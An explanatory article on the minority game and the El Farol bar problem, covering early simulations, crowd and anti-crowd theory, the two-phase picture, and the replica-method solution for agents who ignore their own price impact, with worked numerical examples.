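# Minority games and the effect of an agent's own price impact

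## The minority game and what an agent's own impact is (1994–1997)

A minority game is a repeated game in which many agents each choose one of two sides, and those on the less crowded side win. The physicists Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang introduced it in *Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game* (1997) as a simplified form of a puzzle about a crowded bar. The same structure appears wherever people do better by being where others are not, as with drivers choosing between two roads and, with some reservations, traders in a market.

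Physicists have since solved a large part of the model exactly, and one of their results has drawn attention outside physics. In *Exact solution of a modified El Farol's bar problem*, Marsili, Challet and Zecchina found that agents earn more, and the group as a whole wastes less, if agents allow for their own effect on the total when they judge their options. This is true even though each of the N agents contributes only about one part in N of the total. When there are many agents, even a slight allowance for this effect brings the improvement all at once.

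### The El Farol bar problem

El Farol is a bar in Santa Fe, New Mexico, that had Irish music on Thursday nights in 1988. The economist W. Brian Arthur liked the music but not the crowd, so each week he wondered whether to go, and he realised that other people were wondering the same thing. He turned this into a formal problem in *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (Arthur, 1994). A hundred people decide each week whether to go to the bar, and the evening is worth it if fewer than 60 come. They cannot consult one another beforehand, and they know only how many came in past weeks.

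Each person therefore needs a forecast. Suppose that attendance over the last five weeks was 76, 40, 56, 22 and 35. Someone who expects next week to repeat last week forecasts 35 and goes. Someone who expects a mirror image of last week around 50 forecasts 65 and stays home. Someone who believes in two-week cycles forecasts 22 and goes, while someone who believes in five-week cycles forecasts 76 and stays home. All four forecasts are defensible, and the record gives no reason to prefer one of them.

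No forecasting rule could be right if everyone used it. If all hundred people expected a low turnout, they would all go, and if they all expected a crowd, the bar would be empty. People's expectations therefore have to differ. The economist Willemien Kets concludes in *The Costs of Miscoordination* that if the system settles down at all, it settles into a state in which people continue to differ from one another.

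Arthur had no general solution, so he simulated the problem on a computer. He wrote several dozen forecasting rules and gave each simulated person a random set of them (for example 6, 12 or 23). Each person acted on whichever of their rules had recently been most accurate. Average attendance always converged to 60. Individuals kept changing rules, but on average about 40% of the forecasts in use were above 60 and 60% were below. Arthur explained that this balance corrects itself. If 70% of the rules in use forecast attendance above 60 for a long time, only 30 people would come, and those rules would become less credible than rules that forecast about 30.

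*Statistical Mechanics of Competitive Resource Allocation using Agent-based Models* (Chakraborti, Challet and colleagues, 2013), a review that Zhang and Marsili co-wrote, attributes that average to the unbiased mixture of rules that Arthur happened to use, and notes that other mixtures can give worse results. It still accepts his more general point that people who learn imperfectly from arbitrary rules can reach a tolerable outcome.

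Arthur presented the paper to the American Economic Association in January 1994. In *Foreword to The Minority Game*, Arthur (2004) recalls that his discussant was irritated and pointed out that the problem already had a solution, since people could decide by tossing coins. With a suitably weighted coin, each would go with probability 0.6. Arthur had thought of this but felt that it missed the point, because he wanted to know how people reason when deduction gives them no answer. By his account, economists did not quite know what to make of the paper, but the physicist Per Bak did and began faxing the manuscript to his friends.

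### From the bar to the game

Challet and Zhang made three changes to Arthur's model. They moved the threshold from 60% to one half, which made the two options symmetric. They made public only which side had won, not the attendance figures. Their players' rules predict only the winning side, whereas Arthur's predicted the attendance. Yeung and Zhang (2008) point out in *Minority Games* that these changes greatly reduce the range of possible strategies and make the model easier for physicists to handle.

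They also shift the question to how far attendance swings around its average. The average itself needs little explanation, because the two sides are symmetrical and each attracts half the players on average. Swings are wasteful because whenever the winning side is much smaller than half, more players could have joined it without harming anyone already there.

The game has N agents, and N is usually odd so that one side is always smaller. Before each round, all agents see the same public signal, the *information pattern* μ, which takes one of P values. Each agent holds S *strategies*. A strategy is a table that gives a choice, +1 or −1, for each of the P patterns. Each agent receives its strategies at random before play starts and keeps them unchanged throughout.

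One round then runs as follows.

1. All agents see the current pattern μ.
2. Each agent takes its highest-scoring strategy, looks up μ in that table and makes the choice it finds there, a_i = +1 or −1. A coin toss settles ties.
3. The choices add up to the aggregate, A = a_1 + a_2 + … + a_N.
4. Agent i receives the payoff −a_i A.
5. Every agent updates the scores of all its strategies, including those it did not use. A strategy whose table gives the choice a for pattern μ gains −aA.

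The payoff in step 4 is positive when a_i and A have opposite signs, meaning the agent is in the minority. Each winner gains |A| and each loser loses |A|. Challet and Zhang's original rule gave every winner one point, regardless of the size of the majority. Later papers usually write that rule as −a_i sign(A), which adds a point for a win and subtracts one for a loss. Marsili and colleagues report that the group's behavior is qualitatively the same under either rule, and the linear rule in step 4 is easier to treat mathematically.

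In the 1997 game, the pattern was a record of the last M winning sides, so there were P = 2^M possible patterns. With M = 3 there are 8 patterns, so a strategy is a table with 8 rows, and there are 256 different tables. With M = 5 there are more than four billion tables, and two agents are very unlikely to hold the same one. The pattern affects who wins only because agents react to it. Andrea Cavagna later argued, in *Irrelevance of memory in the minority game*, that the main features of the game remain if a random pattern replaces the real record each round, as long as every agent sees the same one. *Relevance of memory in Minority Games* found small but systematic differences between the two versions. Most of the theory still uses random patterns because they make the mathematics much simpler.

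Just as forecasts in El Farol defeat themselves, the minority game has no best strategy. If one strategy were best, every agent would use it, and all would make the same choice and lose. Challet and Zhang also considered the laziest strategy, which is to always choose the same side and hope to win half the time. If a group of players did this, the others would find that this side won less often and would move away from it until neither side had an advantage.

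The payoffs −a_i A sum to −A² over all agents, because the a_i sum to A. The group therefore breaks even when A = 0, which requires an even number of agents, and otherwise loses. The long-run average of A² is the *volatility*, σ², which equals the agents' average total loss per round.

Agents could avoid some of this loss if they could talk. Marsili and colleagues imagine two agents agreeing to toss a coin and always take opposite sides. Their choices would cancel, and whatever one lost the other would win. The rules allow no communication, so any coordination has to come from the scores.

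### Two rounds by hand

This example has N = 5 agents, P = 2 patterns and S = 2 strategies per agent. In the table below, "+1, −1" means a strategy that gives +1 for pattern 1 and −1 for pattern 2. All scores start at zero, and the opening coin tosses happen to give every agent its first strategy. Pattern 1 comes up in the first round and pattern 2 in the second.

| Agent | First strategy | Second strategy | Round 1: choice, payoff | Scores after round 1 | Round 2: choice, payoff | Scores after round 2 |
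|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1, +1 | −1, +1 | +1, −3 | −3, +3 | +1, −1 | −4, +2 |
| 2 | +1, −1 | −1, −1 | +1, −3 | −3, +3 | −1, +1 | −2, +4 |
| 3 | +1, −1 | −1, +1 | +1, −3 | −3, +3 | +1, −1 | −2, +2 |
| 4 | −1, +1 | +1, +1 | −1, +3 | +3, −3 | +1, −1 | +2, −4 |
| 5 | +1, +1 | −1, −1 | +1, −3 | −3, +3 | −1, +1 | −4, +4 |

In round 1, four agents choose +1 and agent 4 chooses −1, so A = 3. Agent 4 gains 3 and the others lose 3 each, for a total of −9, which is −A². Every strategy that gives −1 for pattern 1 gains 3 points, and every strategy that gives +1 loses 3. Agents 1, 2, 3 and 5 switch to their second strategy.

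In round 2, agents 1, 3 and 4 choose +1 and agents 2 and 5 choose −1, so A = 1. The two winners gain 1 each and the three losers lose 1 each, for a total of −1. The average of A² over the two rounds is (9 + 1)/2 = 5.

If pattern 1 came up again in round 3, all five agents' top-ranked strategies would now give −1. A would be −5 and the group would lose 25, because the agents all learned the same thing from round 1 and would all act on it at once.

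### Coin tossing, the best case and Nash equilibrium

The usual benchmark for σ² is a crowd of agents who ignore patterns and scores and choose by tossing fair coins. Squaring A gives N terms of the form a_i², each equal to 1, plus products a_i a_j of different agents' choices, which average to zero because the coins are independent. Hence σ² = N, and the average agent loses 1 per round. For example, when N = 5, 20 of the 32 equally likely outcomes have |A| = 1, 10 have |A| = 3 and 2 have |A| = 5, so the average of A² is (20 × 1 + 10 × 9 + 2 × 25)/32 = 5.

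With 101 coin-tossers, a typical split is about 56 to 45. The best possible split is 51 to 50, where |A| = 1 and the group loses 1 point per round, about a hundredth of a point per agent. If one agent wins and 100 lose, the group loses A² = 99² = 9,801 points, or about 97 per agent. Agents with strategies and scores lose an amount between these extremes that depends mostly on α = P/N, the number of patterns per agent.

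The coin-tossing state and the best split are both *Nash equilibria*, states in which no agent can gain by changing only its own behaviour. Round 2 above is an example, if one looks at that round alone and lets every agent choose freely. If agent 2 left the winning side, A would become 3 and agent 2's gain of 1 would turn into a loss of 3. If agent 1 left the losing side, A would become −1, so agent 1 would again be in the majority and still lose 1. Round 1 was not an equilibrium, since agent 1 could have turned a loss of 3 into a gain of 1 by choosing −1.

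Every player tossing a fair coin is also an equilibrium. If everyone else tosses a coin, their choices sum to zero on average, and neither side is more likely to win. Kets (2007), in *The minority game*, notes that this is the only equilibrium in which all players behave alike. There are very many equilibria with |A| = 1, and in each of them some players win while others lose.

So a Nash equilibrium can waste N points per round or only one, and players cannot deduce which to expect. No 51–50 split stands out from the others, and without talking beforehand the players cannot agree on who goes where. They could all work out that coin tossing is the symmetrical solution, but each would then have a reason to look for patterns in the others' play and try to do better. Kets gives this as the reason for studying players who learn from scores.

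### Own impact and price takers

Physicists often read the game as a toy market, in which +1 means buy, −1 means sell, and A is the excess of buyers over sellers. When buyers outnumber sellers, the price goes up and the sellers do well, so the minority wins. *Stylized facts of financial markets and market crashes in Minority Games* makes the link explicit by setting the change in log price each period equal to A divided by a constant, the market depth. Marsili and colleagues more cautiously treat the market, at this level, as a convenient language for discussing results.

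An agent's *own impact* is the change in A that its choice causes. A *price taker* is an agent that scores its strategies as if its choice had no effect on A.

Suppose a trader sells one share while 55 others buy one and 45 sell one. A is then 10 − 1 = 9, and the trader gains 9. Had it bought, A would have been 11, the price would have ended slightly higher, and it would have lost 11. A price taker assumes the price would have been the same and so calculates that buying would have lost 9.

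Agents in the 1997 game are price takers, because step 5 uses the same A for every strategy, whether or not the agent played it. Marsili and colleagues think Arthur's bar-goers are probably price takers too, though his paper is unclear on this.

Such an agent leaves out the effect of its own choice on A. Let B be the sum of all the other agents' choices, so that A = a_i + B. The payoff −a_i A then equals −1 − a_i B, because a_i² is always 1. The −1 is the loss from the agent's own impact, and it is the same whichever side the agent picks. Against coin-tossers the second term averages to zero, so the average loss of 1 per round in the benchmark comes entirely from the agent's own impact. With 101 agents, A swings by about 10, but those swings help the agent as often as they hurt it, while its own contribution of one unit always counts against it.

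Challet and Zhang's first simulations may show an early trace of this. Players who switched strategies more often tended to win less, and Challet and Zhang remarked that a strategy with a good record could distract a player and then underperform once adopted. They attributed the switching to confusion among too many alternatives. Price taking would also contribute to the underperformance, since it gives strategies false credit while they are unused.

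## What the first simulations found (1998–1999)

Savit, Manuca and Riolo, at the University of Michigan, ran simulations and found that agents who learn from scores can lose either more or less than agents who toss coins, depending on the ratio α = P/N. They reported this in *Adaptive Competition, Market Efficiency, Phase Transitions and Spin-Glasses*.

### One curve for groups of every size

Savit and colleagues gave each agent two strategies and simulated groups of 11 to 1,001 agents. Most runs lasted 10,000 rounds, but those with the largest groups lasted 100,000. As in the 1997 game, each pattern was a record of the last M winning sides. For 101 agents, they ran the game 32 times at each value of M, with new random strategies each time.

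They measured the variance of the number of agents on one side. When one agent changes sides, that number changes by 1 and A changes by 2, so the volatility of A is four times the variance they reported. For A, coin tossing gives σ²/N = 1. The table shows their results for 101 agents.

| Memory M | Patterns P | α = P/N | Loss per agent, σ²/N | Does the pattern help to predict the winning side? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
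| 2 | 4 | 0.04 | Far above 1 | No |
| 5 | 32 | 0.32 | Below 1 | No |
| 6 | 64 | 0.63 | Lowest of all whole-number M | Yes |
| 11 | 2,048 | 20 | Close to 1 | Yes |

When M was below 6, runs with the same M but different random strategies also gave very different losses.

The effect of adding agents depended on M. With M = 3, σ grew in proportion to N, so doubling the number of agents quadrupled the group's loss and doubled the loss per agent. With M = 16, σ grew in proportion to √N, so the loss per agent did not change with N.

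Savit and colleagues then plotted σ²/N against α = 2^M/N for all their runs, and the points fell almost on a single curve. For example, 51 agents with M = 5, 101 agents with M = 6 and 201 agents with M = 7 all have α close to 0.63 and lose about the same amount per agent. The curve is high when α is small. As α grows, it falls below the coin-tossing level of 1, reaches a minimum, and then climbs slowly back towards 1.

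Their estimate of the minimum, α ≈ 0.5, was rough because P doubles whenever M increases by one. In *The Structure of Adaptive Competition in Minority Games*, Manuca, Li and colleagues used numbers of patterns between powers of two, such as 11, by merging some pairs of records that differed only in their oldest entry. They found the minimum near α = 0.35.

These simulations used the original one-point rule. In *The Minority Game with Variable Payoffs*, Li, VanDeemen and Savit tested whether the curve depended on that rule. In some versions, agents earned much more for being in a very small minority. In another, with 101 agents, a win paid ten times as much if the minority had exactly 43 members. The minimum stayed at the same α, and the curve barely changed except at very small α. Li and colleagues attributed this to agents ranking strategies by their average record. To profit from small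 minorities, most agents would have to take turns winning and accept losing most of the time, and nothing in the scoring leads them to do that. This result supports using the payoff −a_i A instead of the one-point rule.

### Crowds and anti-crowds

As in the five-agent example, the large losses at small α come from many agents learning the same thing at once. Savit and colleagues explained this by following a single pattern through the game.

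Suppose the pattern appears when the scores do not yet favor either choice. The agents split almost evenly, +1 happens to win, and every strategy that gives +1 for this pattern gains a point. A quarter of the agents hold two strategies that give +1 here, a quarter hold two that give −1, and half hold one of each. If nothing else has changed the rankings when the pattern returns, the agents who hold one of each all choose +1. About three quarters of the group then choose +1 and lose. With 101 agents the split is about 76 to 25, so the group loses about 2,600 points, compared with an average of 101 for coin tossing. The strategies that gave −1 now gain a point, which cancels the earlier difference, and the cycle starts again.

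This cycle weakens as the number of patterns grows, because other patterns change the rankings in the meantime. Manuca and colleagues used this to roughly estimate where the crowding should stop.

1. About P rounds pass between two appearances of the same pattern.
2. During those rounds, the gap between the scores of an agent's two strategies wanders at random by about √P points.
3. One point from the pattern's last appearance therefore still decides the choice of only about N/√P agents.
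4. Chance alone makes the split uneven by about √N agents.
5. Crowding dominates when N/√P is larger than √N, which means when P is smaller than N.

The estimate puts the change at α ≈ 1, which is the right order of magnitude. It also explains why the change depends on the ratio P/N rather than on P and N separately.

Neil Johnson and his collaborators Hart and Hui proposed a more general explanation in *Crowd effects and volatility in a competitive market*. They called the agents who use the same strategy a *crowd* and those who use the exactly opposite strategy its *anti-crowd*. The two always choose opposite sides, so their choices cancel and only the difference in their sizes affects A. If n agents use a strategy and n′ use its opposite, the pair adds about (n − n′)² to σ². Ten agents who share a strategy that nobody opposes therefore add 100, while ten split evenly between a strategy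 and its opposite add nothing. Ten agents who all use unrelated strategies add 10, the same as ten coin-tossers.

The formula in *Crowd-anticrowd theory of the Minority Game*, by Hart, Jefferies and colleagues, can be worked through for 101 agents and four patterns. The paper simplifies the game to 2P strategies, where P is the number of patterns, so here there are eight strategies in four opposite pairs. Each agent draws two of the eight at random and uses the one with the higher score. The chance of holding the top-scoring strategy is 1 − (7/8)² = 15/64, so about 24 agents use it. Its opposite always has the lowest score, so an agent uses it only after drawing it twice. The chance of that is 1/64, which gives one or two agents. Across the four pairs, the agents using the better strategy (the crowd) outnumber those using its opposite (the anti-crowd) by about 22, 16, 9 and 3. The squares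 of these differences add up to about 840, or 8.3 times the coin-tossing loss. Individual simulation runs mostly gave values between this figure and half of it.

With more patterns there are more strategies, and some agents hold two poor ones. They have to use one of them, which puts them in an anti-crowd. Hart and colleagues found that with M = 2 the opposite of the most popular strategy was the least popular, while with M = 5 it was also popular. When both are popular, crowds and anti-crowds largely cancel, and σ² is small. With far more patterns, hardly any two agents use the same strategy or opposite ones, so they behave almost independently and σ²/N returns to 1.

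The same reasoning explains why the minimum becomes shallower when agents hold more strategies. Few agents then have to use a bad one, so anti-crowds are small. Manuca and colleagues worked out the extreme case, in which every agent holds every strategy. All agents join the same side every second time a pattern appears, and σ² is N(N + 1)/2, or 5,151 for 101 agents.

When Hart and colleagues added up the contributions of all the pairs, the total agreed closely with the simulated σ for every M. But they took the number of agents using each strategy from the simulation. The test therefore shows that crowds and anti-crowds account for the size of the swings, but it does not predict how large each crowd will be.

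### Predictability and the two phases

Savit and colleagues also counted how often each side won after each pattern. With 101 agents and M = 4, both sides won equally often after each of the 16 patterns. No strategy could do better than chance in the long run, and no agent won more than half the time. With M = 6, some patterns favored one side, and some agents won more than half the time.

Physicists measure this regularity with the *predictability*, H. To calculate it, take the average of A over all rounds with a given pattern, square it, and then average the squares over all patterns:

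H = (1/P) Σ_μ ⟨A|μ⟩²

Here ⟨A|μ⟩ is the average of A when the pattern is μ. Suppose there are two patterns, and A averages +4 after one and −2 after the other. Then H = (16 + 4)/2 = 10, and an agent could profit by choosing −1 after the first pattern and +1 after the second. If A averages zero after every pattern, then H = 0 and knowing the pattern doesn't help an agent. Since the average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance, σ² equals H plus the variance of A around its mean for each pattern, averaged over the patterns. H is the part of the group's loss that an observer could have predicted from the pattern.

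Challet and Marsili, in *Phase Transition and Symmetry Breaking in the Minority Game* (1999), measured predictability with a close relative of H, calculated from which side won instead of the size of A. In their simulations with 32, 64 and 128 patterns, predictability fell as they added agents and vanished at α_c ≈ 0.34, where σ²/N is also lowest. Challet, Marsili and Zecchina, in *Statistical mechanics of systems with heterogeneous agents*, later calculated α_c exactly, as 0.3374.

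This gives the game two phases. In the *symmetric phase*, where α is below α_c, both sides win equally often after every pattern and H = 0. In the *asymmetric phase*, where α is above α_c, at least some patterns favor one side and H is positive.

Outcomes are predictable when agents cannot adapt to every pattern at once. For any pattern, about half of the agents hold two strategies that give the same choice, so switching between them makes no difference. With 101 agents, about 50 choices are fixed, and they typically add up to an imbalance of about 7 towards one side. The other agents can offset this imbalance by switching strategies, but each switch also changes their choices for about half of the other patterns. Agents can remove the imbalance from all patterns at once if there are many agents for each pattern, but some of it remains if there are few.

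The agents also coordinate around the fixed choices. Challet and Marsili simulated a game in which each agent's two strategies were exact opposites, so no choices were fixed. The group then did no better than coin tossing at any α.

Above α_c, some agents are *frozen*, meaning that in the long run they always use the same strategy. Their share is largest just above α_c and drops abruptly to zero at α_c. Challet and Marsili described a frozen agent as having a good strategy that remains better even while the agent uses it. An agent that is not frozen has two strategies, each of which looks better when it is not in use.

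The other change is in what happens when a pattern returns. Above α_c, the side that won last time tends to win again. Well below α_c, the opposite side tends to win, as it does in the crowding cycle. Challet and colleagues later pointed out that this alternation weakens if agents respond less sharply to differences in score. Challet and Marsili took the alternation to mean that the symmetric phase is not completely unpredictable. Somebody who remembered which side won at each pattern's last appearance could bet on the opposite side, but the agents cannot, because their tables are fixed. In this sense, only a market exactly at α_c has no regularity to exploit.

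### Does the record of past winners matter?

In these explanations, the pattern matters mainly because all agents react to it together. In *Irrelevance of memory in the minority game*, Cavagna replaced the real record with random patterns and left the scoring unchanged. He simulated 101 agents and averaged over 100 sets of random strategies. The curve of σ against M matched the original, including the minimum. When he gave each agent a different random pattern, the agents did no better or worse than coin-tossers at any M. Cavagna concluded that agents do not gain by understanding the past.

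Later simulations of both phases limited this conclusion. In *Relevance of memory in Minority Games*, Challet and Marsili used 256 patterns and 200 sets of strategies. They found no difference between real and random records in the symmetric phase, but in the asymmetric phase both σ²/N and H/N were lower with real records. When some patterns favor one side, certain sequences appear more often than others in the record of winners. The agents then effectively meet fewer patterns, which has the same effect as a smaller α.

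The agreement between real and random records in the symmetric phase depended on the small number of agents. In *Memory Is Relevant In The Symmetric Phase Of The Minority Game*, Ho, Man and colleagues simulated up to 3,232 agents and averaged over 1,000 runs. When α was below about 0.2, real records gave a higher σ²/N than random ones, and the gap grew with N. With only 101 agents, variation between runs had hidden this gap.

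Ho and colleagues attributed the gap to the order in which patterns appear. With real records and small α, each pattern tends to come up about once every P rounds. In about 2P rounds, each side wins once after every pattern, and the scores return to where they started. Random patterns come up less regularly, so the scores drift further apart and agents stay with one strategy for longer. That makes crowding slightly less severe. It also means that σ²/N does not depend on α alone when α is very small and the records are real.

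Random patterns are therefore a good but inexact approximation for price takers. Challet and colleagues found that the approximation is much worse once agents account for their own impact on the price.

### What were the agents minimizing?

If every pattern is equally likely, σ² depends only on which strategies the agents use. Challet and Marsili used this to look at how each agent's scores change over time. Let s_i be +1 when agent i uses its first strategy and −1 when it uses its second, and let v_i be the average rate at which the first strategy's score gains on the second's. To a good approximation, they found that

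v_i ∝ −∂σ²/∂s_i

If an agent could reduce σ² by using its first strategy more, that strategy's score tends to rise, and the agent uses it more. Each agent looks only at its own strategies' scores, yet together the agents behave somewhat as if they were trying to reduce the group's total loss. Challet and Marsili saw this as the reason cooperation appears in the game.

σ² cannot be exactly what the agents minimize, however. If each agent simply chose between its two strategies at random, σ² would be about N. A group that truly minimized σ² would never do worse than that, but at small α the simulated agents did far worse. Challet and Marsili reported that the long-run state minimizes a quantity "very similar to" σ² and left the details to a later paper. The open question in 1999 was what that quantity was.

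## The exact solution for agents who ignore their own impact (1999–2000)

Challet and colleagues showed that the agents minimize the predictability, H, in games where every agent is a price taker and patterns come up at random. They then calculated the lowest value of H that a very large group can reach. Marsili and colleagues gave the full derivation, for any number of strategies per agent.

H also accounts for the large losses at small α. In the crowding cycle, A takes large values of opposite sign on successive appearances of a pattern. These cancel on average, so H is zero even though the group loses heavily both times.

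### A fixed part and a variable part

The solution is simplest when each agent has two strategies. Challet and colleagues separate the part of an agent's choice that switching strategies cannot change from the part that it can:

a_i = ω_i + ξ_i s_i

As before, s_i is +1 when agent i uses its first strategy and −1 when it uses its second. The fixed part, ω_i, is half the sum of the two table entries for the current pattern, and the variable part, ξ_i, is half their difference. If both entries are +1, then ω_i = 1 and ξ_i = 0, so s_i makes no difference. If the first entry is +1 and the second is −1, then ω_i = 0 and ξ_i = 1, so the choice equals s_i. Adding up all the agents gives

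A = Ω + Σ_i ξ_i s_i

where Ω, the sum of the fixed parts, is an imbalance that no switching can change. Both Ω and ξ_i depend on the pattern.

For the five agents in the earlier worked example, these sums are short. All five have strategies that disagree on pattern 1, but only agents 3 and 5 have strategies that disagree on pattern 2:

- After pattern 1, A = s_1 + s_2 + s_3 − s_4 + s_5.
- After pattern 2, A = 1 − s_3 + s_5.

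The 1 in the second line comes from agents 1, 2 and 4, who always choose +1, −1 and +1 after pattern 2.

In the original game, an agent always uses its top-scoring strategy. In the solution, an agent instead picks a strategy with probability proportional to e^(ΓU), where U is the strategy's score and Γ is the *learning rate*. When Γ is small, the agent responds weakly to differences in score, and when Γ is infinite, it follows the original rule. Let m_i be the long-run average of s_i. An agent with m_i = 0 uses its two strategies equally often, and a frozen agent has m_i = +1 or −1.

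The volatility is H plus the variance of A around its average for each pattern, and this variance can now be calculated.

1. For a given pattern, the average of A is ⟨A|μ⟩ = Ω + Σ_i ξ_i m_i, and A deviates from it by Σ_i ξ_i (s_i − m_i).
2. If agents pick their strategies independently, the products of two different agents' deviations average to zero.
3. This leaves each agent's own squared deviation. Since s_i² is always 1, the average of (s_i − m_i)² is 1 − m_i².
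4. Averaging over all patterns and adding H gives

σ² = H + Σ_i k_i (1 − m_i²)

Here k_i, the mean of ξ_i² over the patterns, is the share of patterns on which agent i's strategies disagree. It is close to 1/2 when there are many patterns, so the formula becomes σ² ≈ H + N(1 − Q)/2, where Q is the average of m_i² over all agents.

The second term comes from agents switching between their strategies, and frozen agents add nothing to it.

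Suppose the five agents toss coins to choose between their strategies, so that every m_i is 0. The average of A is 0 after pattern 1 and 1 after pattern 2, so H = (0 + 1)/2 = 1/2. The shares k_i are 1/2, 1/2, 1, 1/2 and 1, which add up to 3.5. The volatility is therefore 1/2 + 3.5 = 4, less than the 5 that the group would lose if the agents tossed coins to choose sides.

### Why price takers drive H down

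An agent needs about P rounds to try its strategies against every pattern, so scores change systematically only over periods of that length. Challet and colleagues therefore measure time in units of P rounds, τ = t/P. Simulations at α = 0.4 in *Trading behavior and excess volatility in toy markets*, by Marsili and Challet, support this choice. The time groups took to settle grew in proportion to N, and the curves for groups of different sizes coincided once time was rescaled.

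When P is large, even a small fraction of a unit of τ contains many rounds. By the law of large numbers, the total change in a score over that time is close to its average, so one can replace the random changes with their averages. Dividing all scores by P simplifies the formulas and doesn't change the ranking of the strategies.

1. In a round with pattern μ, a strategy that gives the choice a gains −aA/P. Let D_i be the first strategy's score minus the second's. It changes by −2ξ_i A/P.
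2. Over one unit of τ, each pattern comes up about once. The gap therefore changes at the average rate dD_i/dτ = −(2/P) Σ_μ ξ_i ⟨A|μ⟩.
3. Raising m_i by a small amount raises ⟨A|μ⟩ by ξ_i times that amount. Since H = (1/P) Σ_μ ⟨A|μ⟩², it follows that ∂H/∂m_i = (2/P) Σ_μ ξ_i ⟨A|μ⟩.
4. Steps 2 and 3 contain the same sum with opposite signs, so dD_i/dτ = −∂H/∂m_i.
5. Under the softer rule, m_i = tanh(ΓD_i/2), which rises smoothly from −1 to +1 as the gap grows. Hence dm_i/dτ = −(Γ/2)(1 − m_i²) ∂H/∂m_i.
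6. The rate of change of H is the sum of ∂H/∂m_i × dm_i/dτ over all agents, which gives

dH/dτ = −(Γ/2) Σ_i (1 − m_i²)(∂H/∂m_i)²

No term in this sum can be negative, so H never rises. A quantity with this property is a *Lyapunov function*, and its minima are the states in which the system can settle. Together, the agents remove as much predictability as their strategies allow.

Price taking enters at step 1, where both strategies are scored against the same A. This is why the agents minimize H and not σ². From the formula for σ²,

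∂σ²/∂m_i = ∂H/∂m_i − 2k_i m_i

The last term removes the agent's own average contribution to A. Price takers leave that contribution in, so they follow the slope of H. Challet and Marsili's 1999 approximation used the slope of σ², and the two slopes differ by only this term for each agent.

The five-agent example shows how much the agents lose because of the difference. Suppose that the agents start with equal scores and learn very slowly. At first, every m_i is 0 and A averages +1 after pattern 2. Agent 3's first strategy and agent 5's second strategy both give −1 for that pattern, so the two agents begin to favor them. They stop when m_3 = 1/2 and m_5 = −1/2, because A then averages 1 − 1/2 − 1/2 = 0 after pattern 2, and it still averages 0 after pattern 1. H has fallen from 1/2 to 0, and σ² has fallen from 4 to 3.

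The group could do much better if agents 1, 2 and 4 always used their first strategies and agents 3 and 5 their second. A would then be −1 after pattern 1 and +1 after pattern 2. The volatility would be 1, the lowest possible for five agents, but H would also be 1. Price takers would not stay in this state, because agent 3 would lose 1 point in every round and calculate that its other strategy would have gained 1 point. But if agent 3 switched, A would change sign after both patterns, and agent 3 would still lose 1 point each time.

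### Finding the typical minimum of H

The remaining step is to find the minimum of H for a large group, where each m_i can take any value from −1 to +1. This is difficult because H contains thousands of random numbers from the agents' tables, and these numbers differ from group to group.

Physicists had met the same difficulty in spin glasses, magnetic materials whose atoms exert random but fixed forces on one another. Challet and Marsili had already described the game in these terms, with s_i as an atom's spin, which points up or down. Challet and colleagues treated H as the energy of such a material so that they could use the *replica method*, a technique for finding the typical lowest energy when the forces are random. The calculation has six steps.

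1. **Average over groups.** The tables are fixed disorder, meaning that they are random but do not change during play. When N is large, nearly every draw of the tables leads to the same minimum of H/N, so an average over all draws also describes a typical single group.
2. **Turn the minimum into a sum.** Let Z be the sum of e^(−βH) over all possible states of the group, where β is a positive number. As β grows, the states with the lowest H dominate the sum, and −(ln Z)/β approaches the minimum of H. The number β is only a mathematical device and is unrelated to the learning rate.
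3. **Make copies.** The average of ln Z over all tables is hard to calculate, but the average of Zⁿ is manageable when n is a whole number. Zⁿ describes n copies, or replicas, of the group that share the same tables but have their own values of m_i. Since ln Z is the limit of (Zⁿ − 1)/n as n approaches 0, one finds a formula for whole numbers n and then extends it to n = 0.
4. **Average over the tables.** Every table entry is an independent coin toss, so one can average over the entries separately, and they drop out of the formula. What is left depends on how similar the copies are to one another. The similarity of two copies is their *overlap*, the average over all agents of m_i in one copy times m_i in the other. The overlap of a copy with itself is Q.
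5. **Find the dominant overlaps.** When N is large, one set of overlaps outweighs all others, and one solves a few equations to find it.
6. **Assume that all pairs of copies are alike.** The simplest solution gives every pair of different copies the same overlap, q. This assumption is called replica symmetry.

The last step is safe here because H has a single valley. For each pattern, ⟨A|μ⟩ is a sum of the m_i with fixed coefficients, and H is an average of the squares of these sums, so it is shaped like a bowl, although the bottom may be flat. All copies settle into the same valley, so no pair should be more alike than any other. If H had many separate valleys, copies could end up in different ones and the overlaps would vary from pair to pair. That happens when agents allow for their own impact, and it makes the calculation much harder.

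For price takers, the method reduces N interacting agents to one typical agent and one random number, g, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation 1. The value of g reflects how strongly the agent's tables happen to favor one of its strategies. The agent's average choice is

m = g/(√2 z), limited to the range from −1 to +1

where z is a number that depends on α. Agents with g beyond √2 z in either direction are at the limit. The share of agents inside the limits is erf(z), the error function, which gives the probability that g lies within √2 z of zero. Averaging m² over the bell curve gives

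Q = 1 − e^(−z²)/(√π z) − (z² − 1/2) erf(z)/z²

The calculation also gives the *susceptibility*, χ, which measures how far the m_i shift in response to a small push. It is proportional to β(Q − q). If a group has only one lowest state, two copies of it become almost identical at large β, so Q − q shrinks in proportion to 1/β and χ remains finite. If there is a continuous range of lowest states, the copies can settle at different points in that range and χ becomes infinite.

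### The two phases in numbers

The relation between z and α differs between the phases. Challet, Marsili and Zhang, in *Modeling Market Mechanism with Minority Game*, work through a more general version of the game. For the standard game above α_c, their equations reduce to

α = 2z²(1 + Q) and H/N = ½(1 + Q)(1 − erf(z)/α)²

Below α_c, H is zero, and *Trading behavior and excess volatility in toy markets* gives

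α = erf²(z)/[2z²(1 + Q)]

This second formula applies to agents who learn slowly and start with equal scores. In both phases, σ²/N = H/N + (1 − Q)/2.

For example, when z = 1 below α_c, erf(1) = 0.843 and e^(−1) = 0.368, so Q = 1 − 0.208 − 0.421 = 0.371. This gives α = 0.710/2.742 = 0.259 and σ²/N = (1 − 0.371)/2 = 0.31. With 101 agents, that means about 26 patterns and a loss of about 32 points per round, compared with 101 for agents who toss coins. The table gives this case and four others.

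| Phase | z | α | Q | Frozen agents | H/N | σ²/N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | 2 | 0.110 | 0.12 | None | 0 | 0.44 |
| Symmetric | 1 | 0.259 | 0.37 | None | 0 | 0.31 |
| Critical point | 0.31 | 0.337 | 0.77 | 66% just above | 0 | 0.11 |
| Asymmetric | 0.5 | 0.821 | 0.64 | 48% | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| Asymmetric | 1 | 2.742 | 0.37 | 16% | 0.33 | 0.64 |

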